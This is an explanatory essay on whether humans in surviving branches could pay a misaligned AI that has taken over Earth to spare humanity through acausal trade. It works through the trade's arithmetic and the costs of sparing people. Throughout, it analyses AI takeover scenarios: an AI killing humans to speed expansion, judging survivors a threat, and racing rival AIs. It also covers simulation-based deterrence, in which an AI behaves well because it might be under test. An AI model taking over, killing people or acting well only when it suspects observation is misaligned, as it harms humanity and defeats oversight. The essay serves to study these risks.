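# What it would cost to buy human survival from a misaligned AI by acausal trade

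## The proposed trade and when it pays both sides

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what humans want. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns the case in which such an AI takes control of Earth and, having no use for people, kills them while using the planet's matter and energy for its own goals. Some writers think the AI might have a reason to spare people even if it doesn't care about them. They suggest that in other versions of history, humans kept control of their AI, and their descendants came to control the resources of many galaxies. Those descendants could spend a little of that wealth on whatever the misaligned AIs want, on condition that the AIs leave people alive. An AI that foresaw this offer might get more of what it wants by sparing humanity than by killing it.

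David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 discussion list. Nelson wanted to deter rogue AIs. Humans who succeeded in building a friendly AI would later simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead, rewarding those that behaved well and punishing the others, so a real rogue AI could never be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. In the blog posts that accompany *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson suggested that keeping this promise should take about .00001 of humanity's later resources, or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise it, an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will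 reward. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 essay that decision theory won't save us. Soares held that an AI cooperates only where cooperating gets it more of what it wants, and gives nothing to people who merely threaten it or try to confuse it about where it is. Matolcsi replied that Soares had refuted the weaker proposals but left out the strongest, in which humans who succeed in building a friendly AI give the rogue AI more than they ask for in return.

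Like Nelson, Matolcsi describes the offer in terms of simulations, but regards it as equivalent to a trade between branches of reality. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Soares thought the simulations added nothing to the argument and that the trade was the part worth debating. Soares wrote that the remaining dispute was whether the surviving branches of humanity have enough resources to make the deal worthwhile for the AI.

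### Trading without contact

A branch is one way history can go. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, branches are real, and histories in which humans keep control exist alongside histories in which they lose it. A branch can also be a merely possible world that an agent gives some weight in its reasoning. Branches of both kinds can differ in measure, which is the weight a branch or set of branches carries when outcomes are added up across all of them. For quantum branches, measure is the squared amplitude of the wave function. People in this debate prefer measure to a count of worlds because, as Matolcsi notes, nobody is sure that counting makes sense in an infinite universe.

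The winners are the civilisations that kept control of their AI, and the winning share, w, is their fraction of the total measure in the trade. The AI controls the remaining 1 − w. The winning share can differ from the odds one would give humanity today, though the two are easy to confuse. Soares, in a remark that Matolcsi quotes, points out that a person can put the chance of success at 20% without believing that 20% of branches succeed, because they may not know whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail.

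Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Nothing crosses between branches, so each side has to produce in its own branch what the other values. In branches where no AI took over, people use superintelligent help to work out which AIs could have done so and how each would have treated them. They then use resources to advance the goals of the AIs that would have spared them. If one such AI wants as many paperclips as possible (the field's stock example), they make paperclips. In a branch which that AI controls, it works out that people elsewhere probably follow this policy. It leaves people alive because more paperclips then exist across all branches, though it will never see the extra ones.

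So the AI has to care about what happens in places it cannot reach, as a paperclip maximiser presumably does. An AI that cares only about its own sensations or reward signal gets nothing from paperclips in another branch, and the winners would have to offer it something else.

The trade may not work if only one history is real. Some commenters under Matolcsi's post think it still does, provided the AI follows something like updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to carry out whatever policy looked best before it learned which branch it was in. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, gives a reason for doubt. An agent can gain by committing to a bet before a coin lands, but if it first hears of the bet after the coin has landed its way, it only loses by joining. An agent also can't commit to anything before it exists, so Armstrong describes deals with agents that never exist as insurance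 sold too late. If the other worlds do exist and the agent cares about them, Armstrong sees no such obstacle and counts the deal as classical acausal trade. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger if the branches are real.

### Where the gain comes from

Both sides can gain from the trade only because they value quantity differently. A paperclip maximiser has linear returns: it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. It has no attachment to Earth, and a planet in the winners' branch is worth as much to it as one in its own branch, if the branches have equal measure. Many humans have diminishing returns, valuing each further unit less than the one before. To someone who already has a galaxy, a few more planets matter very little, while the survival of everyone on one Earth may matter a great deal. Matolcsi says in the comments that humans want to keep Earth much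 more than most AIs want to consume it.

The winners can therefore give up planets they would hardly miss to save one they value far more. Matolcsi acknowledges that they do lose something, because they could have filled those planets "with wonder and joy".

### The clearing condition

Matolcsi says that, on the AI's side, the trade should go through as long as the humans spend more planets on it than the victorious AIs sacrifice to keep people alive. A commenter correctly adds that both amounts must be weighted by measure. Matolcsi gives no formula, but one can be derived in a few steps.

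We measure resources in units of everything one civilisation could obtain in one branch, and assume that this amount is the same for the winners and for the AI. We also assume that all the AIs in question want the same thing, no one else is bidding, and the AI values resources linearly.

If the AI kills everyone, it keeps all the resources in its own branches and earns nothing from the winners. Its total is

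1 − w

If it spares people, it gives up some fraction c of what it could have obtained. This is the cost fraction, and the AI's own branches now yield (1 − w) × (1 − c). The winners spend a fraction f of their resources on the AI's goals, the offered fraction. The AI cannot be certain of this payment, so let q, the reliability, stand for the probability, as the AI sees it, that the winners will pay if and only if it spares humans. Its expected total is

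(1 − w) × (1 − c) + w × f × q

Sparing people is the better choice when the second total exceeds the first. Taking 1 − w from both leaves the clearing condition:

w × f × q > (1 − w) × c

On the left is what the AI expects to earn in the winners' branches, and on the right what it loses in its own.

The definition of q includes "and only if" because only a payment that depends on the AI's choice gives it a reason to choose differently. Some winners might be so generous, or so bad at predicting AIs, that they would pay whatever the AI did. Their payment would add the same amount to both totals and cancel out, so the AI could collect it and kill everyone anyway. One commenter worries that the AI may still be poor at predicting distant civilisations during the takeover and just after it, when sparing people costs it most. If its early conduct does not respond to what the winners would do, and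 the winners know this, they have no reason to pay for it.

Soares arrived at nearly the same inequality in the 2024 thread under Matolcsi's post. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, Soares wrote, the offer is worth something to the AI so long as 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than it would cost the AI to preserve the humans. Here 1/X is w and 1/Y is f, and Soares in effect sets q to 1. Read literally, this version leaves out the factor 1 − w on the cost side. The omission hardly matters when winners are rare, since 1 − w is then close to 1, but it overstates the required payment by a ninth at w = 10% and doubles the payment at w = 50%.

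In the same thread, Soares at first thought the proposal asked the AI to give up its whole universe, and supposed for the sake of argument that humans survive in one branch in a billion. The deal would then fail, because c would be close to 1 and w × f would be only a billionth even if the winners handed over everything they had. Another commenter replied that the AI could keep its universe as long as it left people about a planet's worth of resources. In that commenter's example, there are two universes of equal measure, and the AI gives up less than one part in 100 million and receives one part in a million. This is more than a hundred times what it gave up, so it ends up with slightly more than if it had killed everyone. Soares conceded that asking for so little changes the calculation and makes the deal worthwhile.

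Since f cannot exceed 1, there is a limit to what the winners can buy. Winners with a billionth of the measure can buy only what takes less than about a billionth of the AI's resources. To buy half of the AI's universe, they would need more than a third of the measure and would have to give away everything they owned.

Nelson had already worked through a case of this kind in 2007, in notes on the same blog as *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Nelson imagines a reward-seeking AI that scores 1 if it seizes the world and ignores the inhabitants' wishes, and .999 if it seizes the world but respects those wishes. If the AI is actually in a test run by a friendly AI, it scores 0 for ignoring them. Respecting them lowers the reward by .001, so the AI should do so if it thinks it has more than a one in a thousand chance of being tested. The clearing condition gives the same threshold when c is .001, f is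 .999, q is 1 and the probability of a test replaces w.

### What the winners must get in return

The winners must also value the rescue more than the planets they give up for it. Suppose they value a spared Earth k times as highly as they would value, in their own branches, the resources that the AI gives up to spare it. Suppose too that they are confident the AIs will respond, and that the payment is small enough for each planet in it to matter about equally to them. They then lose w × f and gain k × (1 − w) × c. Both sides come out ahead only if the payment w × f is more than (1 − w) × c / q and less than k × (1 − w) × c. Such a payment exists only if k is greater than 1/q.

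If the AI is certain it will be paid, q is 1 and any k above 1 is enough. But for winners who care only about the total quantity of resources in good use, k is at most 1, so no payment suits both parties. Matolcsi likewise admits that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare and would rather fill ten planets than rescue one. Matolcsi relies instead on the ordinary moral wish that one's friends and their children not be killed. That wish must extend to people in branches the winners will never see, because anyone who cares only about their own branch has no reason to pay.

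### A worked example

Let the winners hold 10% of the measure, and let the AI be certain that they will pay if and only if it spares people. With w = 0.1 and q = 1, the clearing condition reads

0.1 × f > 0.9 × c

so f must be more than 9 times c. The winners must pay at least 9 units for each unit the AI gives up, and at exactly 9 the AI is indifferent. The reason is that for every branch in which winners pay, there are nine in which an AI bears the cost of leaving people alive, and the one payment has to cover all nine. A commenter on Matolcsi's post who starts from the same 10% arrives at ten planets of paperclips for each planet with humans, which clears the bar with little to spare.

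In general the lowest price per unit is (1 − w) / (w × q). The figures below follow from that formula.

| Winning share (w) | Lowest price if q = 1 | Lowest price if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 |
| One in a million | about 1 million | about 2 million |

If an AI has no idea whether future humans will keep their word, whether it should accept the trade depends on how generous the offer is. The same thread suggests that such an AI would put the chance at one half and accept anyway. But at a winning share of 10%, it should turn down ten planets for one and accept only if offered more than eighteen (right-hand column).

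Even at a high price per unit, the winners' total payment can be small. Matolcsi's upper estimate is that sparing people for a mere year's delay takes one part in 100 million of the AI's resources. At that figure, winners with a 10% share need to spend a little over nine parts in 100 million of theirs. With a share of one in a million, they would need to spend about 1% of their resources, and with a share below roughly one in 100 million, they would not have enough to make the trade.

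These calculations apply only to an AI that acts on such reasoning. Nelson warned in 2007 that an AI might destroy the world before it considered the argument, and Matolcsi acknowledges that one might refuse to give up a tangible planet for the sake of benefactors it has never seen.

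## What sparing humans costs the AI in sunlight and in delay

Published estimates of the cost fraction, c, range from one in 100 million down to about one in a trillion, and they cover two different losses. An AI that lets people live goes without the sunlight and matter they use. It may also have to delay its expansion into space, which is a far larger loss than the sunlight. Both losses are easiest to estimate for an AI that has no competitor on Earth and is patient, meaning that it cares how much it ends up with but not how soon. Impatience or competition could make c much larger.

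### Earth's share of the Sun

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, estimates how much sunlight an AI would lose by keeping Earth lit. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. If it left a hole for Earth's sunlight, it would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

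The fraction follows from two lengths. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R, with an area of πR². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth therefore catches

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Yudkowsky got the figure from OpenAI's o1 model and checked its rough size using an Earth radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and a distance of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The formula gives 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ for those two lengths.

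Yudkowsky then compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune was $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he won't send it to a stranger just because of that.

Yudkowsky is answering a claim popular among people who want AI to develop faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He argues only that a superintelligence with no interest in people would keep the sunlight, since having to give up very little is not a reason to give it up. He does not argue that people need much. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, and by our calculation that is about four millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth.

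Yudkowsky also considers whether people could buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted one and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could probably make more of what it values with Earth's sunlight than people could, so it would gain more by taking the light than by trading for what people made with it.

This argument works against a trade in goods made on Earth but not against acausal trade, because the winners offer resources in their own branches, which the AI can't seize. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Yudkowsky's essay and two by Soares rebut weak arguments without telling readers that stronger ones exist. The part of Yudkowsky's essay that matters for the trade is its estimate of how much sunlight the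 AI would give up by sparing humans, but it gives that amount as a fraction of the wrong total.

### From one star to the reachable universe

An AI that wants as much as it can get will not stop at the Sun. The most it could get is all the galaxies that probes leaving Earth now could ever reach, given cosmic expansion. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the affectable universe, and his paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and about 20 billion galaxies.

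Ord also estimates that Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and all the stars in the reachable universe together give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's sunlight is therefore about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. If the AI left people the whole Sun, it would lose only 10⁻²⁰ of the total.

Giving up Earth's matter hardly changes the cost. Ord estimates that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and may be impossible to use. Even if the AI can use only the remaining 2%, we estimate that Earth makes up about 10⁻²⁶ of it.

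The AI loses more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Matolcsi acknowledges that the fastest way to colonise space might be to turn all of Earth into a probe factory, which would leave it uninhabitable. To keep people alive, an AI must build its probes more slowly or build them somewhere else, so they leave later.

The AI also loses the time much sooner than the sunlight, which it gives up only once it can build a Dyson sphere. If the winners' offer has turned out to be worthless by then, the AI can still take the sunlight but can't recover the lost time.

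### What a year of delay loses

Cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and every year some of them get too far for a probe leaving Earth to reach. Matolcsi takes two figures for this yearly loss from Ord's paper: about three galaxies, and one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe.

The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year per year. A sphere's volume goes with the cube of its radius, so a small shrinkage takes away three times as large a fraction of the volume as of the radius. The yearly loss is

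3 / 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. At Ord's density of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube a million light-years across, the lost shell holds three galaxies. They actually leave in clumps, since gravity binds galaxies into groups, so three is an average.

With Ord's rounded figure, a delay of T years costs the AI

c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × T

A month's delay would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 60 billion. The formula holds for very long delays, and Ord finds that a million years would lose one part in 5,000 and 50 million years would lose 1%. By the same formula, leaving Earth its sunlight permanently would lose this AI as much as launching its probes less than a trillionth of a second late, and leaving people the entire Sun would lose it as much as a delay of about two thousandths of a second.

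Slower probes barely change the fraction of the reachable region lost each year. If they travel at half the speed of light, the region has half the radius, but that radius also shrinks half as fast. Ord finds that the fraction stays roughly the same for any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

Ord also considers the loss of starlight before anyone arrives to collect it. This loss would be insignificant if a civilisation could extract a reasonable share of the energy in ordinary matter, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. All of these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that they may not hold otherwise.

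Only the extra delay caused by sparing people counts towards c, and an AI may have its own reasons to wait. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves a civilisation's chance of launching successfully by one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to spend time making sure that its probes and successors will share its goals before it sends them out of its control. If it would have spent a year on that anyway, and can build its industrial base on Mars in the meantime, sparing people may add almost no delay.

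### If aliens are expanding too

Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise reach. This is fifty times Ord's figure, because Matolcsi allows for alien civilisations that are expanding towards us and will take whatever the AI is too slow to reach. Matolcsi assumes that the nearest are at least 100 million light-years away, since if they were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. The estimate apparently comes from dividing one light-year by that distance.

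Ord's calculation suggests that this bound may be wrong. A shrinking sphere loses volume proportionally three times as fast as radius, so the true bound might be three in 100 million. We calculate that whether the factor of three applies depends on the number of rivals.

Suppose that rivals surround Earth at a distance of D light-years, and that everyone expands at close to the speed of light. If all start together, the AI meets them halfway, and its territory is roughly a ball of radius D/2. If the AI starts a year late, the rivals cover about a light-year before it sets out, so the meeting point moves half a light-year closer to Earth. The ball's radius falls by a fraction 1/D and its volume by about 3/D. With D at 100 million, the AI loses 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its territory, three times Matolcsi's bound.

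If the AI has only one rival, at the same distance, and both start together, they split the reachable universe in half along the plane midway between them. If the AI starts a year late, this boundary curves back around the AI's side. Far from both homes, a galaxy's direction determines who gets it, and the AI's share of all directions drops from one half to one half of (1 − 1/D). The AI therefore loses 1/D of what it would have had, or one part in 100 million. Matolcsi's bound is right for a single neighbour but about three times too low for an AI with rivals all around it.

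Lower speeds reduce the loss. At half the speed of light, the surrounded AI loses 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. A rival that started long ago increases the loss, because D is then the distance to the edge of the rival's territory rather than to its home. Astronomers could easily miss such a rival because, according to Ord, a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light becomes visible from Earth only when it has covered half the distance to us, and a faster one gives even less warning. The figure of 100 million light-years is Matolcsi's guess about how common such civilisations are, and no sky survey has established it.

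The AI can lose fewer galaxies even when c is larger. The surrounded AI has a territory of only about 470 galaxies, and it loses roughly a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy from a year's delay, compared with three galaxies if it had no rivals. That loss is still a larger fraction of its territory because the territory is so small. Winners in the same kind of universe would also have a small territory, so the clearing condition should still use the fraction.

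### How long the delay would be

The answer now depends mostly on how long sparing people would delay the AI. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI gains between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing humans. Most of this gain comes from speed, because an AI that develops as fast as possible will wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year". Christiano thought this was more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight to a Dyson sphere, and called the energy an AI could get from burning the biosphere a rounding error.

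At Ord's rate, one part in a trillion is a delay of just under two days, and one in a billion is a delay of five years. Christiano's estimate of a month is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which falls within that range, though both the range and the estimate are guesses. Christiano says the delay is hard to work out because it depends on how quickly AI and industry grow after the takeover. Christiano also says that the views common at Soares's institute would suggest hours or days, but finds those views implausible.

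In a simple growth model of our own, the length of the delay depends on how fast the AI's industry doubles. Suppose that sparing people forces the AI to begin with a thousandth of the industrial base it could otherwise have had, so that it needs ten doublings to catch up. If its industry doubles every three days, catching up takes a month. If it doubles every month, the delay is ten months and c is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it doubles once a year, the delay is ten years and c is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the top of Christiano's range. Other things being equal, the AI therefore loses less by sparing humans if growth is explosive.

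Greenblatt returned to the question in September 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would probably lose well under one billionth of the resources they would eventually have. Ord's rate supports this estimate, since a full year's delay would lose a fifth of a billionth.

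### What the AI could preserve

"Sparing humanity" can mean several things, and Greenblatt ranks them by how much the AI would give up. It would give up the most by preserving Earth, which means not letting industry wreck the environment. It would give up less by letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in shelters, and even less by scanning their brains and running the scans as software, which is called uploading.

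Preserving Earth lets people go on living where they live now, with air, oceans and other species. Matolcsi asks for this outcome, with the AI leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years and stepping in only to stop them from destroying themselves. The AI has to either hold back its industry on Earth for as long as that industry could do serious damage, or start again on the Moon or Mercury. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects delays to be harder to avoid there. A reply in that discussion put the delay at less than three years, and probably less than one. Greenblatt's post puts the cost at probably under one billionth, and a three-year delay at Ord's rate would cost 0.6 of a billionth.

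Shelters would keep people physically alive but would not preserve the world they know. They would delay the AI less than preserving the whole planet would, because it would have to slow down only once. It could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then carry on. A delay of a month or less therefore seems more plausible, though nobody has worked out how long it would take to house eight billion people.

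Uploading people would save their minds, or copies of them. Greenblatt suggests it might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, possibly less. That corresponds to a delay of under two days, which leaves little time to round up and scan everyone alive unless the AI does most of the work alongside its other projects. Not everyone would count uploading as survival. Greenblatt treats an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over.

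Keeping people physically alive costs the AI less, relative to uploading them, than one might expect. Greenblatt had suggested that physical survival might cost anywhere from about the same as uploading to a thousand times more. A commenter found even a thousand surprisingly low, since physical survival means feeding people for generations, while uploading could mean storing them without ever running them. The reply was that upkeep hardly matters to a patient AI. Both options require a short pause to gather people up, and the AI loses far more from that pause than from anything people consume later. Ord's figures support this, since they equate the Sun's whole output with a delay of only two thousandths of a second. If uploading takes a trillionth of the AI's resources and preserving Earth delays the AI by a year, preserving Earth costs about 200 times as much, but both remain tiny fractions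 of what the AI has.

### The objection that Earth is too useful to leave alone

Some people think these estimates leave out most of what the AI would lose by sparing humans. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, the user habryka argued that an AI that can't convert Earth into the ideal base for colonising the universe would lose a non-trivial share of the future. Habryka thought the AI might quickly scan people's brains and revive humanity a few years later, but would be surprised if it left current humans alive. Another commenter, Buck, answered with Christiano's estimate, and Matolcsi replied that sparing people should not delay the AI by more than a year.

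The arithmetic supports Buck and Matolcsi, because the delay from a poor starting base would lose the AI very little of the reachable universe. It would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1%. Even if sparing Earth left it with only a billionth of its potential starting base, and its industry doubled only once a year, it would catch up in 30 years and lose six parts in a billion. With alien rivals on every side, it would lose about one part in a million.

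Habryka then granted that the AI might not give up much by leaving people alive once it was certain to win, though still too much to be worthwhile. Habryka thought the AI would lose more from the danger of waiting, because each extra year is another in which someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. Soares had raised a similar worry in 2023, asking why an AI would leave clever antagonists alive when it could take them apart for materials.

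This is a better objection, because a risk of losing everything counts in full. If sparing people delays the AI by T years and adds a probability p that it loses everything, its cost is approximately

c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × T + p

The AI loses as much from a one-in-a-billion chance of total defeat as from five years of delay, and as much from a one-in-a-million chance as from 5,000 years. The estimates of a month or a year therefore cover its whole loss from sparing humans only if people pose almost no threat.

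Christiano thinks humans wouldn't cause serious trouble for a well-established AI, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of it to much less than one in a billion. But if the trouble meant total defeat, the AI's expected loss from a one-in-a-billion chance would be 60 times its loss from Christiano's month of delay. The delay would be the larger loss only if the risk were below about one in 60 billion, or if the AI would recover from the trouble.

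A reply in the same discussion proposed that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards would not need much energy compared with people's bodies, which for eight billion people use about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of the reachable universe's starlight. The AI therefore clearly has enough energy to guard people. It is less clear whether guards could reduce the risk to one in many billions, and nobody in these discussions shows that they could.

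The risk is surely greatest during the takeover, when the AI has few resources and people can still fight back. Christiano allowed that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. Matolcsi agrees that a takeover could be very violent, but doubts that the AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina. The low estimates of c apply to an AI that already has secure control. The risk also depends on what the AI preserves. People free to run their own affairs on Earth are more dangerous to it than people in a supervised shelter, and a stored scan can't do anything. Matolcsi's version of survival delays the AI more and probably puts it at greater risk too.

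### A small share of a very large total

Another objection accepts that the fractions are small but holds that the absolute amount still matters. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposed that preserving Earth would mean giving up one galaxy, which is a billionth of the galaxies the AI could reach but still contains a hundred billion stars. An AI that cares only slightly about people might prefer to have the stars, just as someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

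Another reader estimated how much computation a human body displaces. If computers can perform 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, and keeping a person in minimal comfort takes 100 times their weight in matter, then each second of one person's life displaces about 10³⁹ operations. All the computers now in existence would need around three billion years to perform that many. The reader concluded that no misaligned AI would keep people in their bodies.

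Greenblatt replied to the first reader that some kinds of caring do scale with an agent's resources. An agent may be willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after learning that its resources are vast, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Others in the thread doubted that an advanced AI would care about anything in that way.

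The dispute matters much less for a trade than for an AI that might spare people out of kindness, because if the universe is twice as large, the AI's loss and the winners' payment both double. By the reader's own assumptions, eight billion people need about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms of matter, roughly a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. The AI forgoes an enormous number of operations, but even a very small payment could buy it an enormous number as well.

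### The cost for each option

The table below combines the delays with our three rates of loss: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year with no alien rivals, 10⁻⁸ with one rival 100 million light-years away, and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with rivals at that distance on all sides. It leaves out the risk p, which an AI would have to add to every figure. A month is both Christiano's guess for the delay from keeping Earth livable and Greenblatt's probable upper limit on the delay from keeping people physically alive.

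| What the AI preserves | Delay | c, no alien rivals | c, one rival | c, rivals on all sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, with no delay | None | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Scanned minds | 2 days | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| People in shelters, or a livable Earth if growth is fast | 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| An intact Earth, or shelters if the work goes slowly | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
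| An intact Earth, at the upper limit | 3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

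## How the AI's own goals and rivals change the price

A patient AI with no rivals on Earth loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could obtain if sparing people delays it by a month. An impatient AI, or one racing against others, can lose hundreds of millions of times as much from the same delay. An AI with limited wants may lose almost nothing.

### An AI that wants things soon

To discount the future is to value something less the later it arrives. If an AI discounts at a steady rate of r per year, something t years away is worth e^(−rt) of what it would be worth today. A delay of T years pushes back everything the AI will ever get, so its cost fraction is

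c = 1 − e^(−rT)

If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a month's delay loses it about 0.8% of everything it values. The loss of galaxies to cosmic expansion during that month is tiny by comparison, and would be the larger loss only if the discount rate were below about 0.00000002% a year.

Impatience also makes the winners' payment worth less. They have to finish building their own AI, work out which others they might have built, and agree to pay. Suppose the payment therefore arrives 50 years later than the AI's own gains would have, and that the AI compares calendar dates across branches. At a 10% discount rate, the payment is worth only about 0.7% of its face value. If it arrives L years late, the clearing condition becomes

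w × f × q × e^(−rL) > (1 − w) × c

Even if winners and AIs have equal shares of the measure and payment is certain, a whole universe would not be enough, because the AI gives up 0.8% to receive 0.7%. We calculate that the winners would need at least 55% of the measure to make the trade. The table below gives our figures for lower rates, assuming a month's delay and winners with a 10% share.

| Discount rate per year | c for a month's delay | Value of a payment 50 years late | Lowest f if w = 10% and q = 1 |
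|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.95% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 95% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 61% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 8% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 11 universes |

If the payment came as early as the AI's own gains, the price at a 10% discount rate would fall from 11 universes to 7.5% of one. But the AI would want that 7.5% from whatever the winners can reach soonest. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, and each additional light-year of travel reduces a star's value by almost a tenth. By our estimate, this AI values all the stars it could ever reach about as much as 100 stars delivered today, so nearly all of the billions of galaxies the winners could offer are worth almost nothing to it.

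A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* lists discounting among the drawbacks of delay, but thinks it's unclear how discounting works when simulations and other branches are involved. If the AI discounts by the time it experiences rather than by the calendar, the winners could simulate its takeover and reward it inside the simulation a few simulated days later. Running the simulation 50 years late, or even a million, would then make no difference to the AI.

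Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research list impatience among the main reasons a slight motive to keep people alive might not be enough. Greenblatt sees a danger if a month's delay would set the AI back by much more than one part in a million. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, which is extremely patient by human standards. Greenblatt also says several kinds of preference could make an AI act as if it had a high discount rate, even if nobody would call it impatient.

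Greenblatt also thinks that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less reason to take over, especially if much of the value is gone by the time it succeeds, and is more likely to accept a deal from the people around it. This is a good reason to expect few extremely impatient AIs among those that take over. At a 10% discount rate, an AI loses 39% of the value during a five-year takeover. The argument is much weaker for mild impatience. An AI with a 1% rate loses only about 5% over the same five years, so it has nearly as much reason to take over as a patient one, yet it gives up about 50 million times as much by sparing people.

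### AIs racing one another

Christiano, who guessed at a month's delay, warned that a single AI might be unable to wait that long. If powerful AIs are in conflict, each may have to grow as fast as it can, or seize resources from people, to win. Growing a couple of days faster hardly changes the total the AIs get, but it can greatly change which of them gets it. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that long fights over resources seemed unlikely, and traced the disagreement to the question of how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive lead.

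In a simple model of our own, two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and they eventually divide the universe in proportion to the size of their industries. If one of them waits a month to spare people, it has half as much industry as its rival, and its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a third of what it would have had, or a sixth of a universe. Winners with 10% of the measure would have to give it nine times that, which is one and a half universes. They could make the deal only with more than a seventh of the measure, since at exactly a seventh they would have to give up everything they owned.

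Fast growth reduces what an AI loses by sparing humans if it has no rivals, but increases the loss if it is in a race. If two rival AIs' industries both double every three days, and the universe is divided in proportion to industrial size, an AI that waits a month falls ten doublings behind and gets about a thousandth of the universe. It may get even less. If each galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, an AI that launches from the same planet at the same speed but a month later gets nothing, because it arrives everywhere a month late.

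If the AIs can agree to wait together, neither falls behind, and each loses only what a patient AI without rivals would lose. In our model, the agreement reduces the loss from sparing people by a factor of about 20 billion. But each AI does better by breaking the agreement, because an AI that rushes ahead while the other waits gets two thirds of the universe.

Greenblatt therefore counts a race as a threat to cheap survival only if the AIs can't coordinate and an AI that spared people would lose a substantial share of its resources. An AI that can work out a trade with branches it will never contact should be able to make a deal with a rival it can talk to, though the race may be decided in its first few months, when neither AI is good at checking the other's promises. The winners also get nothing for persuading one AI if the other kills everyone, so they would have to make payment depend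 on what both do. If each AI sees only an even chance that the other will comply, q is at most one half, and the price at least doubles.

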